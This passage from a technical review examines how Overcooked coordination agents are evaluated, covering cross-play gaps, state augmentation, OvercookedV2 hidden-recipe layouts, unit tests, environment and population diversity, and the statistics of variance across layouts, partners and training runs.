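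The scores for individual layouts fit this explanation. PAIRED agents averaged 33 in Asymmetric Advantages but only 3 in Forced Coordination and 1 in Counter Circuit. For the remaining two layouts, the appendix gives 29 for Coordination Ring and 9 for Cramped Room, but the labels are probably the wrong way round. In the same table, the agents trained in the test layouts score 293 in Coordination Ring, where Gessler's specialists managed only 214, and the main text describes Cramped Room as one of the PAIRED agents' better layouts. (The appendix scores for PAIRED average 15.0, not 13.12, which doesn't change the comparison.)

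### Mirrored, rotated and squeezed kitchens

Ruhdorfer and colleagues also tested the SoftMoE agents in transformed kitchens, grouped by how much room the cooks have to move:

| Training | Large | Medium | Small | Squeezed | Squeezed, small | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 18.1 | 13.1 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 13.1 |
| PLR | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| PAIRED | 16.2 | 31.5 | 25.4 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 19.9 |
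| ACCEL | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The paper gives the number of these kitchens as 32 in the text and 28 in one caption. The published averages support 32. If the large, medium and small groups contain eight kitchens each and the squeezed groups four each, the weighted averages are 13.1 for domain randomization and 19.9 for PAIRED, which match the published ones. Those group sizes are plausible because a square kitchen without any symmetry has eight mirrored and rotated versions, while an oblong one has only four that keep its long side pointing the same way.

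PAIRED had the highest average, but all of its advantage came from the medium and small rooms. Domain randomization scored higher in the large rooms and in both squeezed groups, and its scores varied much less between groups. PAIRED was particularly weak in narrow spaces. Ruhdorfer and colleagues mapped where its agents went in their best and worst kitchens, and the worst ones tended to have narrow corridors or long distances between objects. In the best kitchen, PAIRED agents averaged 84 points.

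Ruhdorfer and colleagues conclude from the wide variation in scores that the agents didn't learn strategies that work in any orientation. The group averages alone can't establish this. The medium rooms' average of 31.5 could mean that PAIRED agents scored about 31.5 in all eight versions, or 126 in two and nothing in the other six. Only the second pattern would show that orientation matters, so the scores for each version need to be public. They should also be reported separately for each training run, because pooling good and bad agents could also produce a large spread.

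The experiment also differs from a memorization test because the agents hadn't trained in any of these rooms, so there is no familiar original to compare with a mirrored version. Equal scores across the eight versions would show that an agent's skill doesn't depend on direction, but the agent could still score poorly in all of them, as the PLR agents did.

Maps of where an agent walks can also help test for memorization. The experimenter can mirror the kitchen of an agent trained on one layout and check whether the agent's path mirrors as well. If the agent walks to the pot's old location and tries to use an empty counter, it has almost certainly memorized the position. An agent that reaches the pot but then stands still has a different problem, which the score alone would not reveal.

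### What the Challenge's partner tests can show

Ruhdorfer and colleagues then gave the SoftMoE agents unfamiliar partners in the five original layouts. These partners came from the FCP and maximum entropy (MEP) pools of specialists described in the previous section. Averaging the published scores over the five layouts gives:

| Agent under test | With its copy | With the FCP pool | With the MEP pool |
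|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | – | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| Acts at random | – | 21.0 | 24.6 |
| Trained with PLR | 0.7 | 19.7 | 23.7 |
| Trained with ACCEL | 0.6 | 20.4 | 22.9 |
| Trained with domain randomization | 4.2 | 22.2 | 26.2 |
| Trained with PAIRED | 13.1 | 31.2 | 32.1 |
| Trained in the five test layouts | 216.8 | 70.3 | 87.3 |

Agents trained in the test layouts lose well over half their score when they play with partners from the pools instead of copies of themselves. PAIRED agents gain about 18 points, probably because they scored low with their copies and the pool partners were able to do the cooking task.

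When an agent can't make soup in a kitchen, a clash of conventions with its partner can hardly lower the score. Whether the agent expects traffic to go clockwise doesn't matter if it spends the game in a corner. Comparing its scores with two pools of partners would mainly measure which pool contains better solo cooks.

PLR and ACCEL agents did slightly worse than a player acting randomly with both the FCP and MEP pools. PAIRED agents beat the random player by about 10 points with the FCP pool and 7 with the MEP pool, but at least three quarters of each advantage came from the Asymmetric Advantages layout. In Counter Circuit with the MEP pool, PAIRED agents scored 20.9, below the random player's 22.5. The tests therefore provide very little evidence about how PAIRED agents coordinate in the other four layouts.

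Ruhdorfer and colleagues also matched PAIRED agents from different training runs with each other. In the simpler layouts, some of these pairs scored higher than the same agents did with copies of themselves. They suggest that variety between the runs may make up for some of the overfitting. A simpler possibility is that some runs produced better agents, because a weak agent will usually score more with a strong partner than with another weak one.

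*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, tries to train agents that can handle both changes. Its method generates a kitchen and a partner together, runs several games with the agent, and favors combinations where the agent's scores vary most relative to their average. The paper reports that this method outperformed the baselines on the Challenge. For a partner test in these layouts to be informative, though, an agent must also beat an idle or random player by a margin large enough that a clash of conventions could visibly reduce it.

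## Testing whether a failure with a new partner is a failure to coordinate

Self-play agents usually score far higher than an idle or random player in the kitchen where they trained, so a bad partnership there can lower the score a lot. A new partner can lower the score even when there is nothing for the players to agree on, so a drop alone doesn't show that their conventions are incompatible.

Gessler and colleagues distinguish three causes of failure with a new partner. The agent may be weakly trained, because its training was unstable or settled on a mediocre strategy. It may not know what to do in a situation that only the new partner creates, such as a counter full of plates. Or the players may have incompatible conventions, so that their plans are each sensible but don't fit together. Only incompatible conventions are a coordination failure in the strict sense.

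A small partner gap doesn't rule out weak training. In Coordination Ring, the fictitious co-play (FCP) agents that Kang and colleagues trained scored 159 with copies of themselves and 166 with agents from other runs, so switching partners didn't lower their score. But the group's own method scored 316 with unfamiliar partners in the same layout, almost twice as much.

### Two guessing games

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes a small game with a real convention problem. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can signal to Bob by leaving a light bulb on or off, which doesn't affect the score. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and score 1 point. Bob gains the team 10 points for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and gains half a point if he declines to guess.

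Ten pairs trained in self-play all learned to use the bulb, but "on" came to mean dog in some pairs and cat in others. When an Alice from one run played with a Bob from another, about half of the pairings scored 10 and the rest scored −10. No Bob can read the bulb correctly for both kinds of Alice. Strangers do better if Alice gives up points to remove the barrier, which leaves the team with 5 points.

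Gessler and colleagues' button game looks similar but needs no agreement. Alice presses one of $N$ buttons, and one of $2N$ bulbs lights up. With buttons and bulbs numbered from zero, pressing button $a$ lights bulb

$$2a + p$$

where $p$ is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. Button 3, for example, lights bulb 6 for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. An even number always means cat, whichever button Alice prefers, so Bob can guess correctly with any Alice.

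Self-play agents still failed with new partners. A Bob trained with an Alice who always pressed button 3 has seen only bulbs 6 and 7. If a new Alice presses button 1, bulb 2 or 3 lights up, and he has not learned what it means. Gessler and colleagues also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob had seen every bulb, and he guessed correctly with all ten of the other Alices.

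The average cross-play score can't tell these games apart. In the cat-and-dog game, an equal mixture of 10s and −10s averages zero, and so does a Bob in the button game who guesses blindly whenever he sees an unfamiliar bulb. But the games respond differently to the remedy. Practice with a random Alice solves the button game, whereas in the cat-and-dog game a random Alice's bulb means nothing, so Bob can't learn to read it. In general, unfamiliar situations are to blame if one agent could do well with all of the partners by knowing more about the task. Conventions are to blame if the response that works with one partner fails with another. (In a longer game, an agent may be able to watch its partner and switch conventions.)

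*ConventionPlay* (2026) defines two agents' conventions as compatible solely by whether the agents score highly together, and it identifies conventions from a matrix of cross-play scores. By this definition, the strangers in the button game have incompatible conventions, although the game doesn't require any. The pattern of scores in the matrix is more helpful. In the cat-and-dog game, if Alice 1 fails with Bob 2, then Alice 2 fails with Bob 1, and the runs divide into two groups. In the button game, one of those pairings can succeed while the other fails. Scattered, asymmetric failures therefore suggest, but don't prove, that unfamiliar situations are the cause.

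### Starting practice games from unfamiliar states

To find out which kind of failure occurs in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues gave self-play agents experience of situations that arise with strangers, without letting them practice with strangers. They call the method state augmentation:

1. Create ten agents with different random seeds.
2. Have the agents play games with one another, and save every tenth state.
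3. Train each agent with its own copy as usual, but start each game from a randomly chosen saved state.
4. Empty the store and repeat from step 2, for ten rounds in all.

A saved state records where the cooks are, what they are holding, and what is in the pots and on the counters. An agent might start a game in a blocked corridor with three stray plates because two other agents once ended up there. It and its copy then have to work out how to make soup from that position. The agent gets the same total amount of training as ordinary self-play agents. Jha and colleagues' cross-environment training also widens the range of states, but by changing the kitchen.

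For comparison, this table includes the ordinary agents' scores from the first section:

| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
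| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

(The gap of 8 in Forced Coordination reflects rounding.)

The result is clearest in Forced Coordination, where the agents did no better with copies of themselves than before, but did almost as well with new partners as with those copies. The ordinary agents could therefore learn what they were missing without practicing with a different partner.

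In Coordination Ring, the change in the gap between self-play and cross-play scores understates the improvement. The cross-play score doubled, but the gap stayed wide because the self-play score also rose by 55 points. Cross-play rose from 45% to 74% of the self-play score in this layout, and from 36% to 76% in Counter Circuit. No pairing of augmented agents failed completely in any layout, whereas some pairings of ordinary agents delivered almost nothing.

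The higher self-play score also shows that weak training was part of the original problem in Coordination Ring. All the ordinary agents scored between 200 and 220 with copies of themselves, but some of the augmented ones found strategies that scored about 300. Kang and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents averaged 287 there after three times as much training, so Gessler's ordinary agents had probably settled on a mediocre strategy.

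### The losses that remain

State augmentation nearly closes the gap in Forced Coordination, but the augmented agents still lose about a quarter of their self-play score in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues' claim that it nearly closes the gap across all layouts is therefore too broad.

Differences in skill between agents could explain some of the remaining loss. Suppose that half of the augmented agents in Coordination Ring score 225 with copies of themselves and the other half score 313, which roughly matches the published average and spread. If a mixed pair does only as well as its weaker member, the average cross-play score will be about 245, which is 24 points below the self-play average even without any clash of conventions. That would leave about 47 of the 71 points to explain.

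The rest could come from states that the store didn't cover, especially in Counter Circuit, the largest of the five layouts. It could also come from conventions, since even the agents that Zhang and colleagues trained across generated kitchens split between two habits there. But that example can't show how much the difference in habits lowers the score.

Part of the improvement may come from shared conventions instead of better state coverage. According to Gessler and colleagues, the agents can't form such conventions because no two of them ever train together. But the saved states come from games between the same ten agents that later meet in the test, and all ten practice from the same store. If most of them walk clockwise early in training, many of the saved states will show two cooks partway through a clockwise trip. It's usually quicker to finish that trip than to turn round, so agents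 that began with different habits could drift toward the majority's. Their test partners would then be more familiar than in ordinary cross-play.

Strict zero-shot coordination doesn't allow this method, because designers who work separately can't collect games between their agents. An experimenter could check whether the shared store created a common convention by training two groups of ten, each with its own store, and then pairing agents from different groups. If they do as well together as agents from the same group, it probably didn't. Gessler and colleagues only paired agents from the same group.

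The size of the original gap also varies between studies. In Cramped Room, Kang and colleagues' self-play agents lost 66 points with unfamiliar partners, while Gessler's lost 2. Kang's agents also lost 190 points in Forced Coordination, 246 in Coordination Ring and 126 in Counter Circuit. The two studies agreed only in Asymmetric Advantages, where Kang's agents lost 1 point. One possible reason for the difference is that Gessler's training gave a bonus for unpredictable actions that was four times as large as Kang's, and less predictable agents visit more states. But the networks and the length of training also differed. The small loss that Gessler's agents showed in Cramped Room is due to the training setup as much as to the layout.

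Kang and colleagues' own method trains the agent partly with partners that avoid certain states and so find other ways to do the job. Agents trained this way lost only 17 points in Coordination Ring, which makes it less likely that the 71 points Gessler's agents lost there were unavoidable. The result doesn't show what caused the larger loss, because the method varies both the partners and the situations they create.

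### Is Overcooked unsuitable for testing coordination?

Gessler and colleagues conclude, partly on theoretical grounds, that the original Overcooked is not suitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so neither has information that the other needs. At every step, each can work out all the best joint plans from the current state and play its part in one of them. The cooks should fail only if they pick plans that conflict immediately. But this argument assumes ideal players, and a trained network may keep following its usual plan after its partner has visibly chosen a different one.

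Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a loss in cross-play on the original layouts is not enough to show that the agents have incompatible conventions. Conventions may still contribute, given the remaining losses and the shared store of states. Researchers should therefore not rely on these layouts alone to show that a method prevents arbitrary conventions.

The layouts are still useful for testing whether an agent makes a good teammate, because an agent that freezes when it sees a stray plate is a bad partner, whatever the cause. Gessler and colleagues acknowledge that Overcooked has been a challenging test of ad hoc teamwork, where partners differ more in skill and strategy than agents from separate runs of one training method do.

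### Layouts that hide the recipe

With OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues tried to make a game where knowing every situation isn't enough. In their main experiments, each cook sees only two tiles in every direction, and the starting positions are random. The game picks one of two recipes at random after each delivery. Only one cook can get close enough to see the indicator that displays the current recipe, and the other cook has to make the dish.

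Delivering a correct dish earns 20 points, and delivering a wrong one loses 20. The penalty keeps a cook with access to everything from scoring by ignoring its partner and delivering the two dishes in turn, since that strategy now earns zero points on average.

There are three kinds of layout, each with a simpler and a harder version:

- **Grounded Coordination** is a longer version of the cat-and-dog game. The informed cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to its partner, at a cost. It can also signal for free, for example by putting an ingredient on a counter, but a stranger won't know what the signal means.
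- **Test-Time Protocol Formation** has no button. The cooks learn whether each delivery was correct, so they can try out a signal and settle on its meaning during the game.
- **Demo Cook** has neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can put the right ingredient in the pot, and its partner can work out the recipe from that.

Gessler and colleagues trained both ordinary and state-augmented self-play agents in each layout:

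| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 | −30 | 137 | −12 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 192 | 60 |

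In the first four layouts, the augmented agents cook well with copies of themselves but score below zero with new partners. They may be able to pick up an onion from the counter and cook it, but they can't infer that this particular partner put it there to ask for broccoli.

The results make OvercookedV2 a useful control for the earlier experiment. State augmentation should help when unfamiliar states cause the failure, but not when new partners lack an agreed way to communicate. The results mostly fit this pattern, including those from the simple Demo Cook layout, where augmentation helped most. In that layout, an ingredient in the pot indicates the recipe without any prior agreement, so an agent that has seen enough half-filled pots can learn to infer the recipe from them. This doesn't explain why the wide version improved much less.

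The control also gives some evidence that practicing from the same store of states isn't enough to create common conventions, because augmented agents didn't understand one another's signals. But the shared store could still spread walking habits, since a single saved state shows which direction two cooks are walking but usually not what a signal means.

OvercookedV2 differs from the original game in several ways besides the hidden recipe. Its agents see less of the kitchen, start in random places, and use a larger network with memory. A closer control would keep these differences but show both agents the recipe. If agents that had not trained together then did well in the same layout, the earlier drops in score could be attributed to the hidden recipe.

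Partners that have never played together can succeed in these layouts. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports positive cross-play scores in all six layouts for programs written by language models.

### Unit tests for states and partners

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, had earlier proposed a way to look for these problems without retraining the agent. They borrowed unit tests from software engineering, which check a program on specific inputs that might break it. Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right response is obvious and checks whether it responds that way within a time limit.

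The tests fall into three groups. (Knott and colleagues call the partner tests "agent robustness".)

| Type of test | Right response depends on | Example | To pass, the agent must |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The kitchen, whoever the partner is | A finished soup is on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| Partner | What the partner is visibly doing | The agent is blocking its partner's path | Move out of the way |
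| Partner with memory | What the partner has done so far | The partner has stopped moving | Take over the partner's jobs |

A trained agent's behavior can change with details that shouldn't matter, so each test has several versions with slightly different positions. Knott and colleagues ran the tests 50 times and recorded the share of successes. They also tested a planning program, which passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests, so the tests can be passed. None of the agents they trained with reinforcement learning scored above 65%.

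Models with similar average scores can perform very differently on these tests. Knott and colleagues compared two models of human players, one that imitated recorded games and a planning program with settings fitted to the same kind of data. Their average scores with a varied set of partners were close, at 72 and 78, but the imitator passed 21% of the state tests and the planner passed 81%.

Knott and colleagues also tried a forerunner of state augmentation. They started some training games from states in recordings of two people playing together, so they didn't need to collect states from the test partners. The agents then did better on the unit tests, but their average scores with the varied partners stayed the same or fell. This seems to conflict with Gessler's result, where wider coverage raised scores with strangers considerably. A likely reason is that Knott's agents had trained with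 models of people and the test partners were models of the same general kinds, so games with them may rarely have led to the odd situations in the unit tests.

The groups of tests overlap. Starting from recorded states improved performance on the partner tests as well as the state tests, perhaps because a partner standing in a doorway also puts an agent in an unfamiliar state if the copy it trained with never stood there.

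The unit tests also leave out most conventions by design, because Knott and colleagues discarded situations where the right response was ambiguous. If one cook is already holding a plate, the other should fetch an onion, so this situation makes a good test. If both cooks are empty-handed, each could fetch either item, and the best choice depends on what the partner prefers. Failing a state test is good evidence that an agent can't handle that state, but an agent could pass every test and still clash with a partner over who fetches the plate.

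A high score with a new partner doesn't necessarily show coordination either. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) count the times one player's action supplies something the other then uses. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other cooks it in a soup that the team delivers. Passing an object back and forth doesn't count. When they paired trained agents with people in kitchens where one cook can do everything, the teams often scored well with very few such exchanges. A small partner gap in such a kitchen may only mean that the agent didn't need its partner's help.

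### A sequence of checks

When an agent does well with its copy and badly with a stranger in its training kitchen, an experimenter can look for the cause as follows:

1. **Check both players' skill.** Compare the agent's self-play score with the best that specialists achieve in that kitchen, and confirm that the stranger is competent there.
2. **Replay the failures.** Save the states where the team stops making progress, and start new games from them with the agent's copy in the stranger's place. If the agent has a memory, clear it first. If the team stays stuck, the state itself is a problem. If it recovers, the cause is more likely to be something the stranger does next, or something the agent remembers.
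3. **Widen the starting states.** Retrain the agent with its copy from a broad range of states, taken from recordings or from agents that won't appear in the test. Then test it again with the same strangers. A large improvement points to poor state coverage, although the agent may also have learned to recover from clashes.
4. **Change one habit of the partner.** Use a pair of planning programs like the clockwise and counterclockwise ones suggested earlier. If the agent can handle the states that arise with both but scores much lower with one program, a convention is probably responsible.
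5. **Run a control with a hidden recipe.** Give agents the same wider training in the simple Grounded Coordination layout. If the training removes the loss there too, check whether the agents have learned to press the button. If they still rely on free signals and strangers understand them, the training has probably leaked information about the test partners.

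## Analysing results across partners and environments

The results of every test described so far depend on which kitchens, partners and training runs the experimenter used. A method can look better because it trained in an easier kitchen or because its test partners were unusually easy to work with. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) was an early study that controlled for some of these factors.

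### Four games with matched training levels

The study used four games with procedurally generated levels. In its version of Overcooked, two players make tomato soup in small kitchens, and each player sees only the area around it. In Capture the Flag, two teams of two compete. In Traffic Navigation, eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding. In HarvestPatch, six players collect apples, which grow back only if the players leave other apples nearby.

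One experiment varied the number of training levels. Each agent trained with copies of itself on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, then played on 100 held-out levels. The other varied the number of agents that learned together. Populations of 1, 2, 4 or 8 agents (and 16 in Capture the Flag) trained on a single level, and every agent got the same amount of training regardless of population size.

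McKee and colleagues repeated each condition several times and matched the levels across conditions. Within each run, the smaller sets of training levels were contained in the larger ones. In the first run, for example, the single level was one of the ten, and those ten were among the 100. The first single-level run also used the same level for every population size. Without this matching, populations of eight might have seemed better than single agents just because they happened to train in kitchens with the pot next to the serving area.

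### The effect of more training levels

The gap between the average score on training levels and on held-out levels shrank in all four games:

| Training levels | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 59 | 359 | 211 |
| 10 | 14 | 30 | 343 | 177 |
| 100 | 4 | 8 | 249 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0 | 52 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 11 |

Overcooked agents trained in one kitchen scored 360 there and 0.4 in held-out kitchens. Training in ten kitchens hardly helped. Agents trained in 10,000 kitchens scored 284 in those kitchens, about a fifth less than the single-kitchen agents scored in theirs, but they also scored 274 in new ones.

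According to McKee and colleagues, the gap approaches zero at around 1,000 levels. That fits Traffic Navigation, but the Overcooked agents still lost more than a sixth of their score at 1,000 levels. The published test finds no significant difference between the Overcooked gaps at 1,000 and 10,000 levels (p = 0.35), but it pools the variation from all five conditions. The single-kitchen gaps had a standard deviation of 103, while the standard deviations at 1,000 and 10,000 levels were both below 10. If only those last two conditions are compared, the difference of 42 points is almost ten times its standard error.

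The gap between scores on training levels and new levels can also shrink without much improvement on the new levels. In HarvestPatch, about 70% of the reduction came from a lower score on the training levels and 30% from a higher score on new ones. Some levels have far more apples than others, so the ten single levels may have been ones with many apples.

### Mixing players with different training

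McKee and colleagues also had agents play with others that had trained on different numbers of levels. They present the results as matrices in which the row gives the number of levels that one player trained on, the column gives the number for the other players, and each cell gives the row player's score. In Capture the Flag, the rows and columns represent teams. Each game has one matrix for a level that all the agents trained on and another for the held-out levels.

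In the held-out Overcooked kitchens, the score rose steadily as either player was trained in more kitchens. Some of that rise came from partners being more competent.

This is less of a problem in the shared training kitchen, where every player has practiced. Two single-kitchen agents worked together fairly well there, but scores generally fell when a single-kitchen agent was paired with one trained in more kitchens. Each run produced only one single-kitchen agent, so the two were presumably copies of the same agent. If so, the drop is at least partly an ordinary partner gap. The best teams in the training kitchen had trained in 100 or 1,000 kitchens rather than 10,000.

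The same analysis needs care when players don't share a reward, as in HarvestPatch. The highest scores went to players that had trained on one level and joined five players that had trained on 10,000 levels. The lowest went to players that had trained on 10,000 levels and joined five that had trained on one, possibly because the broadly trained players left apples to grow back and the others ate them. A player may therefore score well with strangers in this game by leaving them fewer apples.

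### The effect of larger populations

Behaviour was more diverse in larger populations. McKee and colleagues estimated how likely two members of a population were to choose different actions in the same situation. In Overcooked, this probability rose from 0.15 in populations of two agents to 0.54 in populations of eight.

They then tested agents from different populations together, on the level they had all trained on. In Overcooked, the average score was 200 for agents that had trained alone, 264 for populations of two, 281 for four and 303 for eight. The analysis of variance gives F(3,76) = 5.2 (p = 0.008), so the four averages differed about five times as much as chance variation between runs would produce on average. In Capture the Flag, a chess-style rating rose from 751 for agents that trained alone to 1,145 for populations of 16, with the largest increase between populations of one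 and two.

Population size had no detectable effect in HarvestPatch or Traffic Navigation, but these tests used five runs for each population size, while Overcooked had 20. With five runs and the same averages and spread, the Overcooked result would have been F = 1.3, which is far from significant. A 95% interval for the benefit of eight agents over one, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, extends to nearly a fifth of the score in both HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation. The data therefore make a 52% improvement like the one in Overcooked very unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest improvement.

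The published analysis also treats all 80 runs as unrelated, even though the same 20 Overcooked kitchens appear at every population size, so differences between kitchens count as noise. Comparing populations within each kitchen would remove those differences. Increasing the population from one agent to two added 64 points, which wasn't significant on its own (p = 0.10) but might have been in a within-kitchen comparison.

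### The missing combination

McKee and colleagues varied the number of levels only for agents that trained alone, and varied population size only for agents that trained on a single level. The study therefore can't show whether varied partners help more or less when an agent also trains on many levels. A few populations of four agents did train on 1,000 HarvestPatch levels, but the researchers used them only to check their measure of behavioral variety.

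A full design would train every combination. The smallest useful version has four conditions, which combine 1 or 1,000 training kitchens with 1 or 8 agents. Each condition would need about ten runs with matched kitchens. Every trained agent would be tested with familiar and novel partners, in both familiar and novel kitchens. The novel partners would be the same set of competent held-out partners for every agent. Unlike in Zhang's foraging experiment, the learning algorithm would stay the same across conditions.

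The Overcooked agents in McKee's study each took three days to train on one graphics card. At that rate, the smallest version would take 540 card-days, and all 20 combinations of the original level counts and population sizes up to eight would take 2,250. Training the held-out partners would add to both figures.

### Why more episodes can't replace more layouts

An experimenter who tests an agent in five kitchens with ten partners usually wants to know how it would perform in other kitchens and with other partners, so the ones tested are samples. Psychologists likewise test a sample of people on a sample of words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that researchers often average over the words and analyze only the variation between people. The result may then depend on the particular words used, and too many false findings look significant.

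Suppose one agent plays $r$ episodes with each of $n_p$ partners in each of $n_e$ environments. The variance of its mean score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{S}) = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_e} + \frac{\sigma_{pe}^2}{n_p n_e} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_p n_e r}$$

- $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between partners, because some are better teammates in every kitchen.
- $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between environments, because some kitchens yield more soup with every partner.
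- $\sigma_{pe}^2$ is the variance from particular combinations, such as a partner that does unusually badly in one kitchen.
- $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between episodes with the same partner in the same kitchen.

The square root of the total is the standard error, which measures how far the mean would typically be from the average over all the partners and kitchens that the samples represent. As an illustration, let the standard deviations be 30 for partners, 60 for environments, 40 for combinations and 50 for episodes, with 10 partners and 500 episodes per pairing:

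| Source of variance | 5 layouts | 100 layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | 90 | 90 |
| Layouts | 720 | 36 |
| Combinations | 32 | 1.6 |
| Episodes | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Total | 842 | 128 |
| **Standard error** | **29** | **11** |

The experiment with five layouts already includes 25,000 games, and playing a million more in those layouts wouldn't noticeably lower its standard error. Treating the 25,000 games as independent would give a standard error of 0.6, which is about 50 times too small. Playing one game per pairing in 100 layouts takes only 1,000 games and gives a standard error of 11.

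The layout variance in this example is realistic. Among McKee's Overcooked agents, training scores had a standard deviation of 103 across runs with one kitchen and 37 across runs with ten. The 37 is close to the 33 expected if differences between kitchens caused nearly all the variation and each run averaged over ten of them.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured these sources of variance in a single-player grid game by training two kinds of network 30 times each and testing them on 64 maps. For the simpler network, using only 64 maps left so much uncertainty that no number of training runs could estimate its success rate on new maps to within 5 percentage points. Based on the published variance, that precision would require at least 140 maps.

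The same limit appears in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 22 benchmarks for language-model agents. Scores on these benchmarks depend partly on the software that connects a model to its tools. Because the benchmarks covered few such programs, even infinitely many extra tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

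### Standard errors for the gaps

Comparing two conditions cancels some of the variation. If familiar and novel partners play in the same kitchens, a kitchen that yields little soup lowers both averages and leaves the partner gap unchanged. Differences between kitchens don't cancel this way in the environment gap, because the familiar and novel conditions use different kitchens.

In the illustrative case, with ten partners and five kitchens of each kind, the standard error would be about 16 points for the partner gap, 39 for the environment gap, and 11 for the interaction. The interaction's is smallest because differences that apply equally to every partner or every kitchen cancel out. These figures assume that no kitchen is especially hard for strangers as a group. If some are, the standard errors for the partner gap and the interaction would be larger, and the experimenter would need more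 kitchens.

For an agent trained in only one kitchen, the average over familiar kitchens includes only that kitchen. The experimenter can address this by training other agents in other kitchens, as McKee and colleagues did.

### Training runs are samples too

The formula treats the tested agent as fixed, which is appropriate for someone deciding whether to use that agent. A claim about a training method also has to allow for differences between training runs. Suppose agents from different runs vary with a standard deviation of 40. With 100 layouts, the standard error then rises from 11 to 17 if ten runs are used, and to 42 if only one is used.

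The standard error shrinks as the experimenter adds runs, so it doesn't describe how much the runs differ. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two common algorithms 100 times on each of 59 single-agent control tasks. The scores often had a long tail or two peaks. In one task, about 30% of the runs failed, with scores more than one standard deviation from the mean. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Two peaks are particularly likely in cross-play, where some pairs share a convention and others clash, so with ten or so runs it's best to show every pair's score.

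Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend a bootstrap for studies with few runs. It repeatedly samples the available runs at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average each time. The spread of these averages gives a confidence interval. Their version resamples runs within each game but keeps the set of games fixed, so the interval accounts for variation between training runs but not between games. An experimenter who wants to draw conclusions about new kitchens has to resample the kitchens as well.

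For cross-play, the bootstrap should draw agents rather than pairs, because one bad agent can lower the score of every pair it appears in. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and each agent appears in nine of them.

### Fitting a mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model can estimate the gaps and the sources of variance together. Let $a$ be 1 for a novel partner and 0 for a familiar one, and let $b$ be the same for the environment. A simple model of one episode's score is

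$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a + \beta_2 b + \beta_3 ab + u_{\text{run}} + u_{\text{partner}} + u_{\text{env}} + u_{\text{pair}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the score with a familiar partner in a familiar environment, $-\beta_1$ is the partner gap, $-\beta_2$ is the environment gap and $\beta_3$ is the interaction. These are fixed effects, since the experimenter chose the conditions and wants to know the values of these coefficients. The $u$ terms are random effects for the runs, partners, environments and pairs that happened to be sampled, and the model estimates how much each kind varies. $\varepsilon$ is the variation between episodes.

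*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) explains how to test an effect in such a model. To test the interaction, the experimenter fits the model with and without $\beta_3$, then checks whether including it makes the observed scores sufficiently more likely.

This simple version assumes that playing with a stranger lowers the score by the same number of points in every kitchen, apart from variation specific to each pair. The general model from Judd and colleagues instead lets the effect of a condition vary across sampled items. In Overcooked, each kitchen would have its own partner gap, and each partner that plays in both kinds of kitchen would have its own environment gap. Leaving out this variation when it exists makes the average gaps look more certain than they are.

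A mixed-effects model can handle unequal numbers of games and some missing combinations, but it can't fix a design that never separates two factors. If each partner plays in only one kitchen, the data can't show how that partner would do in another. Hardy and colleagues point out that a Bayesian model may still produce an estimate in such cases, but the estimate comes from its prior assumptions. Scores near zero violate the usual assumption of normally distributed noise. For pass-or-fail results, Hardy and colleagues use a logistic model, which measures any interaction on a different scale.

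### What five hand-picked layouts can show

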